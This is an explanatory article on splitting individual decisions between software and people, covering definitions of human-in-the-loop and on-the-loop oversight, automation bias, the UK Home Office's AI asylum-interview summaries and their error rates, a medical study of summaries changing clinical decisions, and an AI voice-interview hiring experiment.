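# Human final decisions on algorithm-prepared summaries, and human-overseen automated decisions

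## How can a decision be divided between an algorithm and a person?

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers decide many individual cases, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, whether a traveller gets a visa, or which applicants get an interview. Traditionally, a member of staff reads the file and decides. Many organisations now give part of that work to software, and they can divide it in two main ways.

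In one arrangement, software gathers the facts of a case and condenses them into an algorithm-prepared summary, which a person uses to make the decision. The software may be a large language model, an AI system that has learned from text how to read, condense and write documents and hold conversations. In the other arrangement, called human-overseen automation, software produces the decision and a person can review, change or stop it.

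Other arrangements fall between the two. Software can attach a risk score to the file, which is a number for how likely some outcome is, or recommend a decision that a person may accept or reject. The most automated arrangement is end-to-end automation, where software handles a case from receipt to notification and no person acts on it.

### Four stages of a decision

Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work that a machine can take over into four functions. In a benefits office they would look like this:

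- Information acquisition is collecting the raw material, such as the claim form and the medical records.
- Information analysis is working out what the material means, by condensing it, comparing entries or predicting what will happen.
- Decision and action selection is choosing between the options, here an award or a refusal.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice, by sending the letter and starting the payments.

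Each of the four functions can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the other three. Software might retrieve every medical record automatically while staff do all the reading. Within analysis, software sorts documents by date at a low level of automation, marks conflicting entries at a higher level, and writes a finished account of the claimant's condition at a very high level.

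Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, use the phrase "degree of automation" for the total amount of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes on part of a later one. An alarm that names the emergency has a higher degree than one that merely sounds, and one that also advises on the response has a higher degree still. The exact division matters because automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues put it, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

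### One claim, five designs

In this invented example, Anna Reyes, 54, has applied for a disability benefit. She packed orders in a warehouse until she injured her back. To qualify, she must be unable to do any regular work for the next twelve months. Two entries in her 300-page file seem to conflict. In March a surgeon wrote that she cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, and in July a physiotherapist wrote that she was walking well.

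When the algorithm only prepares a summary, the caseworker sees two pages of text with links to the file. The summary includes both entries, and the screen shows no suggested outcome. The caseworker has to weigh the evidence, choose between award and refusal, and write the reasons. If they do nothing, the claim stays in the queue undecided, which is hard on a claimant without a wage but doesn't amount to a refusal.

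If a risk score is added, the same two pages come with a figure at the top, a 35% chance that Reyes will still be unable to work in a year. If the score is calibrated, about 35 of every 100 claimants with that figure will still be unable to work in a year. The caseworker still has to decide the claim, and also has to work out how much weight to give the 35%, since the rule doesn't include a percentage. An agency could settle that with a cut-off, such as refusing claims below 50%, but the score would then be a recommendation. Without a cut-off, the claim stays undecided until the caseworker acts.

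In the recommendation design, the screen shows the word "refuse", a few sentences of reasons, and the summary underneath. The claim does not proceed until the caseworker accepts the recommendation or overrides it by deciding differently. One choice may take more effort than the other. Suppose accepting takes one click, while overriding takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature. The caseworker still has full power to choose, but refusing the claim is easier.

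In an automatic decision with review, by contrast, the software refuses Reyes's claim and schedules the letter for Friday. A reviewer sees a list of the week's several hundred decisions, including hers, and can open any of them, change the outcome or hold the letter back. The reviewer does not have to open her case, and if they do nothing, the letter goes out and she receives no benefit.

Under end-to-end automation, software takes in the form, requests the records, refuses the claim and sends the letter. Staff have no duty to review the case, and a person sees it only if Reyes appeals.

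Of the four stages, the summary automates acquisition and much of analysis. The score automates more of the analysis, and the recommendation also automates part of selection. The two automatic designs add implementation.

### Gates, switches and loops

The software does a little more in each design than in the one before, but only the step from a recommendation to an automatic decision changes what happens if the caseworker does nothing. The result is then a refusal, whereas in the earlier designs no decision is made.

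Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the same break in the numbered levels of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. On the scale these are neighbours, one notch apart. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role has changed in kind, from a gate to a switch, and they build their definitions on this:

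- A person is *in the loop* of a decision process if no run of the process can produce an effective decision without that person's contribution.
- A person is *on the loop* if the process produces decisions by default, when nobody outside it steps in, but that person could step in to prevent, modify or override one.

A compulsory sign-off is therefore a gate even if the signer never reads a word. What people on the loop can change also depends on when they review the decisions. A reviewer who checks the week's refusals before the letters go out can still reverse the decision on Reyes's claim, while one who checks a month later can only change how the software treats later claimants. Other people set limits in advance on what the software may decide. When decisions are automated end to end, these limits and later audits are the only human control left.

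Each label also applies to a single decision, not to a whole system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but routes around traffic automatically. Likewise, software might decide alone whether to send Reyes for a medical examination, while a caseworker decides on the award. The caseworker would be in the loop for the award but not for the earlier decision about the examination, which affects what evidence exists.

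Not everyone uses "human in the loop" this way, which causes confusion. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) points out that in machine learning the phrase often refers to training, where people provide input to improve a model. Someone who labels examples for a benefits model may be in the loop in that sense without ever handling a claim.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons, makes nearly the same distinction as the gate and the switch. A robot with a human in the loop needs a command before it selects targets and uses force, while a robot with a human on the loop acts under an operator who can override it. But *Human Agency and Oversight*, which sets out guidance from the European Union's expert group on AI, defines "in the loop" as the capability for a person to intervene in every decision cycle. A reviewer with a veto over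 each letter has that capability, so Reyes's automatic refusal would count as in the loop under this definition but as on the loop under Baum and Laux's. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person is in the loop when they do the task in place of the AI, and on the loop when they review its output. The caseworker who must approve every recommendation is therefore on the loop by that definition, though Baum and Laux would put the same caseworker in the loop.

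In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the metaphor of a human "in the loop" is misleading because it merges two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, normally without expecting them to act. In robotics, the term refers to a control loop, in which sensors send readings to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the motors, so a person supervising the loop steers the machine. A benefit decision does not flow back to its sources, so they consider "loop" a poor description of it, and a convenient one for anybody who wants a system to sound safer than it is. They want designers to ask more specific questions, such as whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person forms a view, and whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or waits for an instruction.

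In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) distinguish human-in-the-loop work, which centres on the algorithm and uses people to improve its performance, from "algorithm-in-the-loop" processes, which centre on the person. In the second type, for example, a judge receives a risk score and makes the final decision. The summary, the score and the recommendation in Reyes's case are all of this type.

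The reversal matters in practice because, if the person decides, an evaluation has to measure the person's decisions, and the algorithm's accuracy is not a substitute for measuring them. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) therefore sets three standards for people who use an algorithm: they should predict more accurately with it than without it, they should be able to judge how well they and the algorithm are doing and rely on it accordingly, and their use of it should be free of bias by race, gender and other sensitive attributes. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) similarly objects that in several systems called "human-in-the-loop", the human is in control and the AI assists.

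### Why a summary is not neutral

Software that summarizes a file does part of the analysis, even when a person makes the decision and the software seems only to report. Cutting 300 pages to two drops more than 99% of the file, and choosing what to keep requires some view of what matters. This selection goes beyond acquisition, which is only fetching the records.

Reyes's two entries show how much the choice of what to include in a summary can matter. A summary could keep only the more recent entry, because newer evidence seems better, and the caseworker would read that she walks well. It could also merge the two into "mobility improving", a phrase that appears nowhere in the file. But the legal test is whether she can do *any* regular work, including a desk job, and a desk job depends on whether she can sit. The surgeon's sentence may therefore be the most important one in the file. Software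 that keeps it for that reason has, in effect, already compared the evidence with the legal test.

A bad selection is also harder to spot than a bad recommendation. A caseworker who sees the recommendation "refuse" can disagree with it, but has no particular reason to look for a sentence that the summary left out. Wilson and colleagues make the general point when they call what automated monitoring provides "curated information".

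The same thing happens in control rooms. Manzey and colleagues built three aids for operators of a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The most limited aid diagnosed the fault and left the operator to plan and make the repair. Another also listed recommended actions, and the most automated one carried them out once the operator confirmed. Even the diagnosis-only aid, which formally leaves the decision to the operator, narrows that decision, because an operator who accepts that a valve is leaking is unlikely to order a repair to a sensor.

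Baum and Laux ask whether the person could, at least in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. They contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score alongside their own reasoning, with a surgeon who can see the boundaries of tissue only through an augmented-reality display. They treat this as a matter of degree. A caseworker with easy access to the full file and an afternoon to read it is like the judge. A caseworker without that time is closer to the surgeon, because they know the claimant only through the software's summary.

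### When a decision amounts to an approval

An agency can also formally require a human decision without getting one in practice. Suppose it uses the recommendation design and expects a caseworker to decide 80 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves six minutes for each 300-page file. The caseworker accepts the software's recommendation to refuse Reyes's claim, and accepts nearly every other recommendation. Although every claim needs the caseworker's approval, the outcomes are almost exactly those the software would have produced alone. Baum and Laux call this rubber-stamping and do not count it as oversight. Human Rights Watch reasoned similarly about weapons, and classed a robot with a human supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

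There is a more exact way to describe what a person can contribute. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and carry on with the answer. Here the program is the software and the oracle is the person. A question counts as a "real query" only if the computation forks at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The option to stop the machine with no output does not count as a branch. This yields three set-ups:

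- In *trivial monitoring* the machine asks no real queries. The output is a fixed function of the input (a total function), and the person can only let it through or stop it.
- In *endpoint action* the machine asks exactly one real query and the answer is the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction* the machine asks more than one real query, perhaps with no limit set in advance. This is a Turing reduction.

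Their example is a route planner, which can show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the destination, timing and stops with the driver from the start. In Reyes's case, giving someone a screen with only "confirm" and "stop" buttons is trivial monitoring, however senior that person is. Deciding from a summary is endpoint action. It becomes involved interaction if the caseworker can ask the software for every entry about sitting, read the result, and then ask for more.

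This is a useful check on a design, but it covers only what the person *could* change. The hurried caseworker with 80 claims a day has a real choice on every screen, so the set-up counts as endpoint action even though the caseworker doesn't use that choice. An honest description of an arrangement needs to include both the power the screen gives the person and how often they use it.

A person in that position may still serve the agency by taking the blame. Chiodo and colleagues use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes on accountability when a system fails, so that a faulty system can stay in use. Green and Chen worry about a related problem, an "empty cycle of oversight", in which an organisation brings in an algorithm to improve on people's judgement and then relies on those same people to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

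### Reliance and joint performance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. The caseworker who accepts "refuse" without opening the surgeon's report shows this bias. Manzey and colleagues, who take the term from Mosier and Skitka, describe two ways it happens. Some people never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, while others look at it but discount it because the computer gave a different answer, so more reading time would help only the first group.

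Over-reliance means accepting machine output that is wrong, as when Reyes qualifies for the benefit but the caseworker follows the software's recommendation to refuse it. Manzey and colleagues call this a commission error. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is correct, as when the software rightly recommends an award but the caseworker refuses it, remembering the software's mistake on a claim last week. A caseworker can easily avoid under-reliance by accepting every recommendation, or over-reliance by overriding every one, but either approach causes the other error.

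Two more terms, augmentation and complementarity, describe how well the person and the machine do together. Suppose an agency takes 100 old claims whose right answers it knows. A caseworker alone gets 80 right, and the software alone gets 88. If the caseworker with the software gets 85, that is augmentation, because the person does better with the machine than alone. This result meets Green and Chen's standard of accuracy, even though it is three fewer than the software gets alone. Complementarity requires the two together to do better than either does alone, which here means getting at least 89 right. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* uses this stricter standard, under the name "complementary performance".

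The right comparison depends on what the agency would otherwise do. If it would never let software decide a disability claim alone, the software's 88 is irrelevant and augmentation is a real gain for claimants. If the software already decides claims and the agency is considering adding a reviewer, the reviewer has to raise the total above 88. Otherwise, the agency needs a reason other than accuracy to add one, such as giving Reyes someone who can correct a mistake.

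## How does software turn a case file into a summary, and how good are the results?

Software that summarises a case file has to collect the documents, extract facts from them, select the facts worth keeping, condense those into a short text, and present that text to the person who decides. A large language model extracts, selects and condenses more or less at once, so nobody can observe these steps separately. The division is still useful because each step can introduce a different error, and a caseworker can notice some of these errors much more easily than others.

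### Where the errors come in

The software can miss a record when it collects the case file. Anna Reyes's surgeon may work at a hospital whose system the benefits agency can't reach, or may have sent a handwritten page that the software can't read. The summary will then match every page the software could read but omit the surgeon's opinion.

The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, uses a tool that avoids most of this problem by summarizing a single document, the transcript of the applicant's interview. But transcripts have gaps too. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes officials who asked applicants to limit their answers and who explored the important facts too little. Even a perfect summary of such an interview leaves out the facts that the interview missed.

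Extraction can produce false details because a language model writes text that fits its input and its training, and sometimes no document supports that text. For example, it may change "twenty minutes" to "two hours" or attribute the physiotherapist's remark to the surgeon. In July 2026 a UK judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). WIRED did not report whether either of the ministry's asylum tools was involved.

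Software can lose context when it selects what to include in a summary. Suppose an asylum applicant gives two different dates for an arrest, and ten pages later explains that the interpreter had mixed up two calendars. If the software keeps both dates but drops the explanation, the summary accurately reports what the applicant said but makes the applicant look like a liar. This error is harder to catch than a date that the software made up, because a caseworker who checks the two dates against the transcript will find them both there.

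Summarising a case file can slant its emphasis. The same page could be summarised as "she fled after two arrests" or as "she claims that police arrested her twice before she left". The summary could open with the arrests or with the applicant's weak answer about her route to Britain. None of these versions gets a fact wrong, so it is hard to say what a checker should mark as an error.

The last step, presentation, determines how many of these errors a caseworker can correct. If each sentence in the summary links to its source page, the caseworker can check a suspicious detail in seconds and recover lost context by reading the surrounding text. Links don't help with omissions, because missing information has no sentence to link from.

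The Home Office's other tool answers questions about conditions in an applicant's country of origin, so the caseworker also has to ask the right question. It draws on the ministry's own country policy notes and its replies to information requests. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, objects that the notes are slow to update and are themselves summaries, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries". A fact can therefore be lost when the note is written or when the tool summarises it, and a link back to the note lets the caseworker find only the second kind of omission.

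### The 2024 pilots

Asylum caseworkers spend much of their time on interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and on looking up country policy. The Home Office tried both tools in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, published in April 2025, compares caseworkers who had a tool with others in the same offices who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Country-policy search |
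|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60 in the first phase, 45 in the second | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Follow-up interviews | 11 | 10 |

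Caseworkers saved the 23 minutes when reviewing transcripts. This was a 32% saving, which implies that reviewing took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Caseworkers said the summary reminded them what the claim was about. Some saved hardly any time, and blamed the lack of references to the transcript. The designers had left those out to keep the pilot technically simple.

With the search tool, about 12 of the 37 minutes came from preparing for the interview and 25 from writing the decision.

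To see whether decisions got worse, assessors took a sample of decisions from each group and scored them with Calibre, the ministry's system for recording the quality of casework. For both tools, a similar share of decisions passed in each group. For the interview summaries, none of the reasons assessors gave for failing a decision involved the tool.

The survey answers on interview summaries were mixed. Of those who replied, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would go on using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in what it contained. That last figure has had a long career. Ministers repeat it and so do critics, usually as a share of "users" or "caseworkers". With 26 replies, 23% is six people. (The Home Office ran a second survey, got six replies from 45 caseworkers, and left it out of the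 analysis.)

A higher share of the search tool's users responded (78%). They reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of respondents were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately. But only 54% said they would keep using it. Some saw no benefit over searching the notes directly, which is hard to reconcile with a saving of 37 minutes a case.

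### What the pilots could not detect

Technical specialists checked the interview summaries for accuracy before any caseworker saw them. They judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and those cases went ahead in the ordinary way. This was a sensible precaution with real asylum claims, but it meant that the pilot measured how caseworkers do with summaries that have already been vetted. It did not test whether caseworkers would notice a wrong date or a missing arrest, which is the most important question about this arrangement.

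The vetting affects the other results too. The published figure of 23 minutes covers only the caseworker's time and does not subtract the time specialists spent checking. The 9% includes only what the specialists noticed. Their ordinary job includes scoring colleagues' decisions, and Tuckett reports that when senior caseworkers re-checked that kind of work in the year to October 2025, they found only 38% of the checks satisfactory.

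Caseworkers timed themselves, and they knew whether they had the tool. In the summary pilot they logged only about three cases each per eight-week phase, with or without the tool, so either they had a light load or many cases went unrecorded. The Home Office picked the offices because they were available. For the search tool, it checked that both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, but it reports no such comparison for the summary tool. If the summary group had shorter transcripts, that would account for part of the 23 minutes.

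The finding on decision quality is weaker than it sounds. The ministry does not give the size of the sample, but even if assessors had scored all 334 and 95 logged cases, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the two groups. This assumes that about half the decisions in each group passed, in line with Tuckett's figures for April 2024 to March 2025, in which 51% of sampled asylum decisions were satisfactory. If 9% of summaries are faulty and one faulty summary in five spoils a decision, the pass rate would fall by less than two points, which is too little to detect in any sample from a pilot of this size. The finding of "no impact on quality" therefore rules out only a large decline.

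Calibre's data is not very reliable. For the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated from its records that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. An internal review had already found problems with the data after a move to a new version of the system.

None of the caseworkers the evaluators interviewed about over-reliance felt that the summary had influenced their decision, or that it could. These answers are hard to interpret. A caseworker who never saw the applicant's explanation of the two dates can't report that its absence influenced them, and the people in Manzey and colleagues' account who discount evidence against the machine presumably don't feel influenced either. The evaluators could have tested over-reliance directly without much difficulty, by planting known errors and omissions in some summaries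 of closed cases and counting how many caseworkers found them.

The evaluation acknowledges much of this. It describes the pilots as small and the offices as unrepresentative. It recommends fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating the tools again afterwards on a larger scale.

### From pilot to every caseworker

The search tool spread first. Tuckett found that all the asylum decision-making units had it by July 2025, and that its effectiveness and reliability "were varied". In a survey of 252 caseworkers that closed that August, 95 had used the search tool, six had used the summary tool, and more than half had not used any AI tool. Of the 138 who rated the accuracy of the AI tools they had used, 72 (52%) agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, 21 disagreed, and the rest were neutral. That is well below the pilot's 79%, although the question also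 covered other tools. These included Copilot and ChatGPT, which inspectors found staff had used against the rules in interviews and decision letters.

The summary tool took longer, and official statements about when it arrived are inconsistent. On 20 April 2026 Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that it had "not yet been rolled out operationally", according to *Asylum* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business. The site also carries his answer of 28 April that the tool had become operational the day before, and another answer of the same date that describes it as "not yet fully operational". Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, draws on later ministerial letters and replies to information requests, and dates the rollout to all asylum caseworkers to April 2026. The largest pilot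 group had been 60, whereas Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Sheffield asks about asylum applications* (2026) includes a minister's answer that the Home Office employed the equivalent of 2,028 full-time asylum caseworkers at the end of 2025.

In April, an MP raised the gap in the pilot, asking what the ministry was doing to ensure that caseworkers did not receive summaries with missing or inaccurate information. Norris replied that the tool cannot decide a claim, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He added that staff could report errors in the search tool to an inbox, and that the ministry was setting up one for summaries.

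None of these measures stops a faulty summary from reaching a caseworker, which means the ministry has dropped the pilot's filter, at least as a check on every summary. It now relies mainly on caseworkers reading the transcript themselves, the one safeguard that the pilot did not test.

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and the London university SOAS, object that caseworkers have no duty to verify the software's output against the original. This is compatible with what the minister said, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript, as the rules require, without comparing it with the summary line by line. A caseworker who reads the transcript attentively will probably catch a false date anyway.

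Caseworkers may not be reading the full transcripts. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved were minutes of reviewing transcripts. But caseworkers might still be reading everything, only faster. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of caseworkers said that their unit always or often uses the "interview-decide" model, in which the official who held the interview also decides the claim. That official might get through the transcript faster after a reminder, and could check the summary against their own memory. A caseworker who inherits the claim from a colleague has no memory of the interview. Separate times for the two situations would go a long way towards settling the question, but the ministry has not published them.

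The working conditions don't encourage caseworkers to read slowly. In the same survey, 86% of caseworkers disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% believed senior managers put quantity ahead of quality.

### Error rates after the rollout

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live use between April and July 2026. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a news report on the October investigation, states that 22% failed the first check. A second check covered 56 summaries, and 30 of them failed, about 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group calls both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

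The summaries are probably worse in live use than in the pilot, though the two were checked differently. In the pilot, specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or lacked information. In live use, according to a Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts of the interview, but a poor relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The usefulness criterion is broad and might catch some omissions. Still, more summaries failed the live test even though it appears less strict than the pilot about omissions, which are the errors caseworkers are least able to spot.

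Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 checks covered about 0.3% of summaries. It assumes some 70,000 cases in four months, which looks too high because, by Tuckett's account, the entire queue of claims awaiting a first decision had fallen below 50,000 in November 2025. The ministry hasn't disclosed the number of summaries. If it was only 10,000, specialists would have checked about one in fifty, and at a failure rate of 15%, about 1,500 unfit summaries would have gone to caseworkers.

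Illingworth found that the inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in those four months. People under-report through voluntary channels, and some caseworkers surely spotted an error and used the transcript without reporting it. Even so, this is the only published evidence on whether caseworkers catch faulty summaries in practice, and it is not encouraging. There is no such evidence for the search tool, and ministers confirmed in August that testing of it had stopped.

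Applicants could also spot an omission at once. They can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see or correct the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that one exists. Open Rights Group has also obtained a critical legal opinion on this point.

The group also doubts the efficiency gains. According to its analysis, the monthly number of first decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These changes may not be due to the tool, because the queue had shrunk, staff turnover was high, and the mix of cases may have changed. But they do show that a saving of 23 minutes on one task, if it's real, is small compared with the other factors that determine how long a claim takes.

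In June 2026 the UK's information regulator, the ICO, let the Home Office withhold further material about the pilot evaluation (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson repeated in October that the tools "do not make decisions on claims" and said the ministry had committed to publishing updated evaluations. The borders inspector, who was then choosing topics for the following year, had asked Open Rights Group for more information.

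Those evaluations may soon be out of date. The tools run on a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family (Open Rights Group names GPT-4o, WIRED names GPT-4), and OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. A newer model may well make fewer errors, but it will also make different ones, so error rates from 2024 or 2026 won't apply to it and someone will have to measure them again.

### Do people decide differently from a summary?

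All the asylum figures concern either the summary or the caseworker's speed. To learn whether summaries change decisions, a researcher has to give some people the original text of a case and others its summary, then compare their decisions. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this for medicine in *The MedPerturb Dataset*.

The researchers started with 100 written case descriptions, some from questions for the US medical licensing exam and some from dermatology. For each case, they set up a conversation between two copies of GPT-4. One played a doctor and asked one short question at a time until it reached a diagnosis. The other played the patient and answered in everyday language, using only what was in the description. GPT-4 then rewrote the patient's answers as a third-person summary. This gave three versions of every case: the original, the conversation and the summary.

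The readers were 36 US medical students, though the paper mostly calls them clinicians. Three students read each version of a case and answered yes or no to whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in to be seen, and whether the patient needed a test, scan, referral or other medical resource. No student saw two versions of the same case, so none could fill gaps in a summary with details remembered from another version.

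When the students read summaries instead of the original descriptions, they recommended self-management more than 30% more often and allocated resources 20% less. Their agreement with each other was highest on the originals and below 0.21 on the summaries, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Why would a summary make a patient seem less ill? Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the generated text may hide or leave out clinically relevant information, so that symptoms look milder. Their own procedure hints at where this happened. The instructions for the final step told GPT-4 to change nothing except the grammatical person. If it obeyed, most of the loss came earlier, in the conversation, where a fact survived only if the "doctor" thought to ask about it, and where the "patient" had to swap medical terms for plain words. That makes the experiment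 a test of a whole chain, from questioning to summary, and a less direct test of what happens when software condenses a 300-page file. (An AI that asks the questions raises problems of its own.)

The students were also early in their training, and experienced doctors might be more inclined to ask what a thin summary has left out. Different students read each version and they often disagreed, so some of the changes in individual cases are just differences between readers, although that shouldn't move the averages in one direction. The study had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it shows that people decided differently but not whether they decided worse. Sending more patients home is an improvement if the original descriptions prompted needless tests. Either way, the format affected decisions that should depend on the patient.

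Gourabathina and colleagues observe that most studies in which people evaluate medical text from language models had asked them to rate its accuracy, consistency with the facts or fluency. Few had looked at clinicians' own decisions, and most of those were controlled trials. A summary can score well on all three ratings and still lead its reader to a different decision, as the two arrest dates would.

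The same experiment also casts doubt on checking summaries by having another model read them. The researchers put the three questions to four language models, which on the whole gave similar answers whether they had the original, the conversation or the summary. An agency that tested its summaries by comparing a model's decisions on each version would have found almost no difference, while the students reading the same texts were sending many more patients home.

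## What changes when an AI also conducts the interview?

An AI that conducts the interview creates part of the case file, whereas a tool that summarises a case works from a file that already exists. The AI chooses the questions and which answers to follow up, and a person later decides the case from the transcript, a recording or the software's notes.

Suppose the benefits agency uses software to interview Anna Reyes by telephone. It asks how far she can walk, whether she can dress herself and whether her back is improving, but never how long she can sit. The transcript is complete and the summary matches it, so a caseworker who compares the two finds nothing wrong. A fact that software drops from an existing file is still somewhere in the file, but no page records how long Reyes can sit, so the caseworker has to notice that a question is missing.

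Human interviewers miss questions too, as Tuckett's inspection of asylum interviews showed. So it matters whether the AI asks better or worse questions than the person it replaces, and what happens when the person who decides wasn't at the interview.

### An experiment with 70,000 job applications

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest test, run with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. The company received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs between March and June 2025. The 67,056 eligible applications were randomly split into three groups, in which applicants spoke to a human recruiter, spoke to an AI voice agent, or chose between the two.

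The human and AI interviewers used the same guide, which had up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the transcript, the audio recording and the test results, and decided whether to offer a job.

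In the human group, the recruiter who made the decision had also conducted the interview, while in the AI group the recruiter had never spoken to the applicant. The experiment therefore changed both who asked the questions and whether the decision-maker was present, and its results show only their combined effect.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
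| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

PSG's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 61% predicted that the AI's interviews would be lower quality, and 48% predicted that fewer of its applicants would stay in the job.

The percentages count everyone assigned to each group, including people whose AI interview went wrong. In the transcripts, the voice agent had technical failures in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue talking to an AI. There were still gains, though they were modest in absolute terms. For every 10,000 applicants, about 100 more received an offer and 80 more were at work a month later.

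The result doesn't seem to come from recruiters being more lenient with applicants they haven't met. They scored the AI's interviews slightly higher, averaging 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale, but leniency should lead to worse hires, and the hires were no worse. About 56% of offers in the AI group produced a worker who was still there after a month, against 53% in the human group.

The AI interview didn't select people who stay longer once they start, though, since about 82% of those who started work lasted the month in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an account of the study from Jabarian's business school, gives a 6% gain in retention for people who had started the job, but in the paper that gain is among everyone who accepted an offer, many of whom never started. A month is also a short time, even in an industry with very high turnover. In a revision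 of the same paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI could interview them at any hour, even right after the invitation. Those who chose it had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human (47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 on the analytical part). In a survey that 14% of invited applicants completed, people rated the two kinds of interview about equally, though they found the AI less natural. A smaller share reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3%) than with a human interviewer (6.0%).

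Hiring at PSG took longer when the AI conducted the interview. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median wait for an interview fell from 0.51 days to 0.32, but the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.58 days to 6.69, and the whole process took 22 days instead of 19. These figures are calendar days and don't measure how long a recruiter spent on each case. Still, a recruiter who conducts an interview can decide as soon as it ends, while one who receives a recording has to find time to review it.

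After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which the paper discloses.

### Why the AI's interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel had transcripts for 34,109 applications. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, and the human recruiters covered 5.5. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'.

The researchers then looked at which features of the human-led interviews were associated with job offers. Applicants were more likely to get an offer when the conversation had more exchanges and when they used a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences. They were less likely to get one when they asked more questions or often murmured agreement. The AI-led interviews had more of the features linked to getting an offer and less of those linked to not getting one. Jabarian and Henkel conclude that the AI drew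 out more of the information recruiters use.

Their 2026 revision calls this "controlled variance". PSG had 131 recruiters evaluating applicants, and each will have had good and bad days on the phone. If the AI asks its questions in much the same way every time, while still following up on individual answers, differences between transcripts are more likely to reflect differences between applicants.

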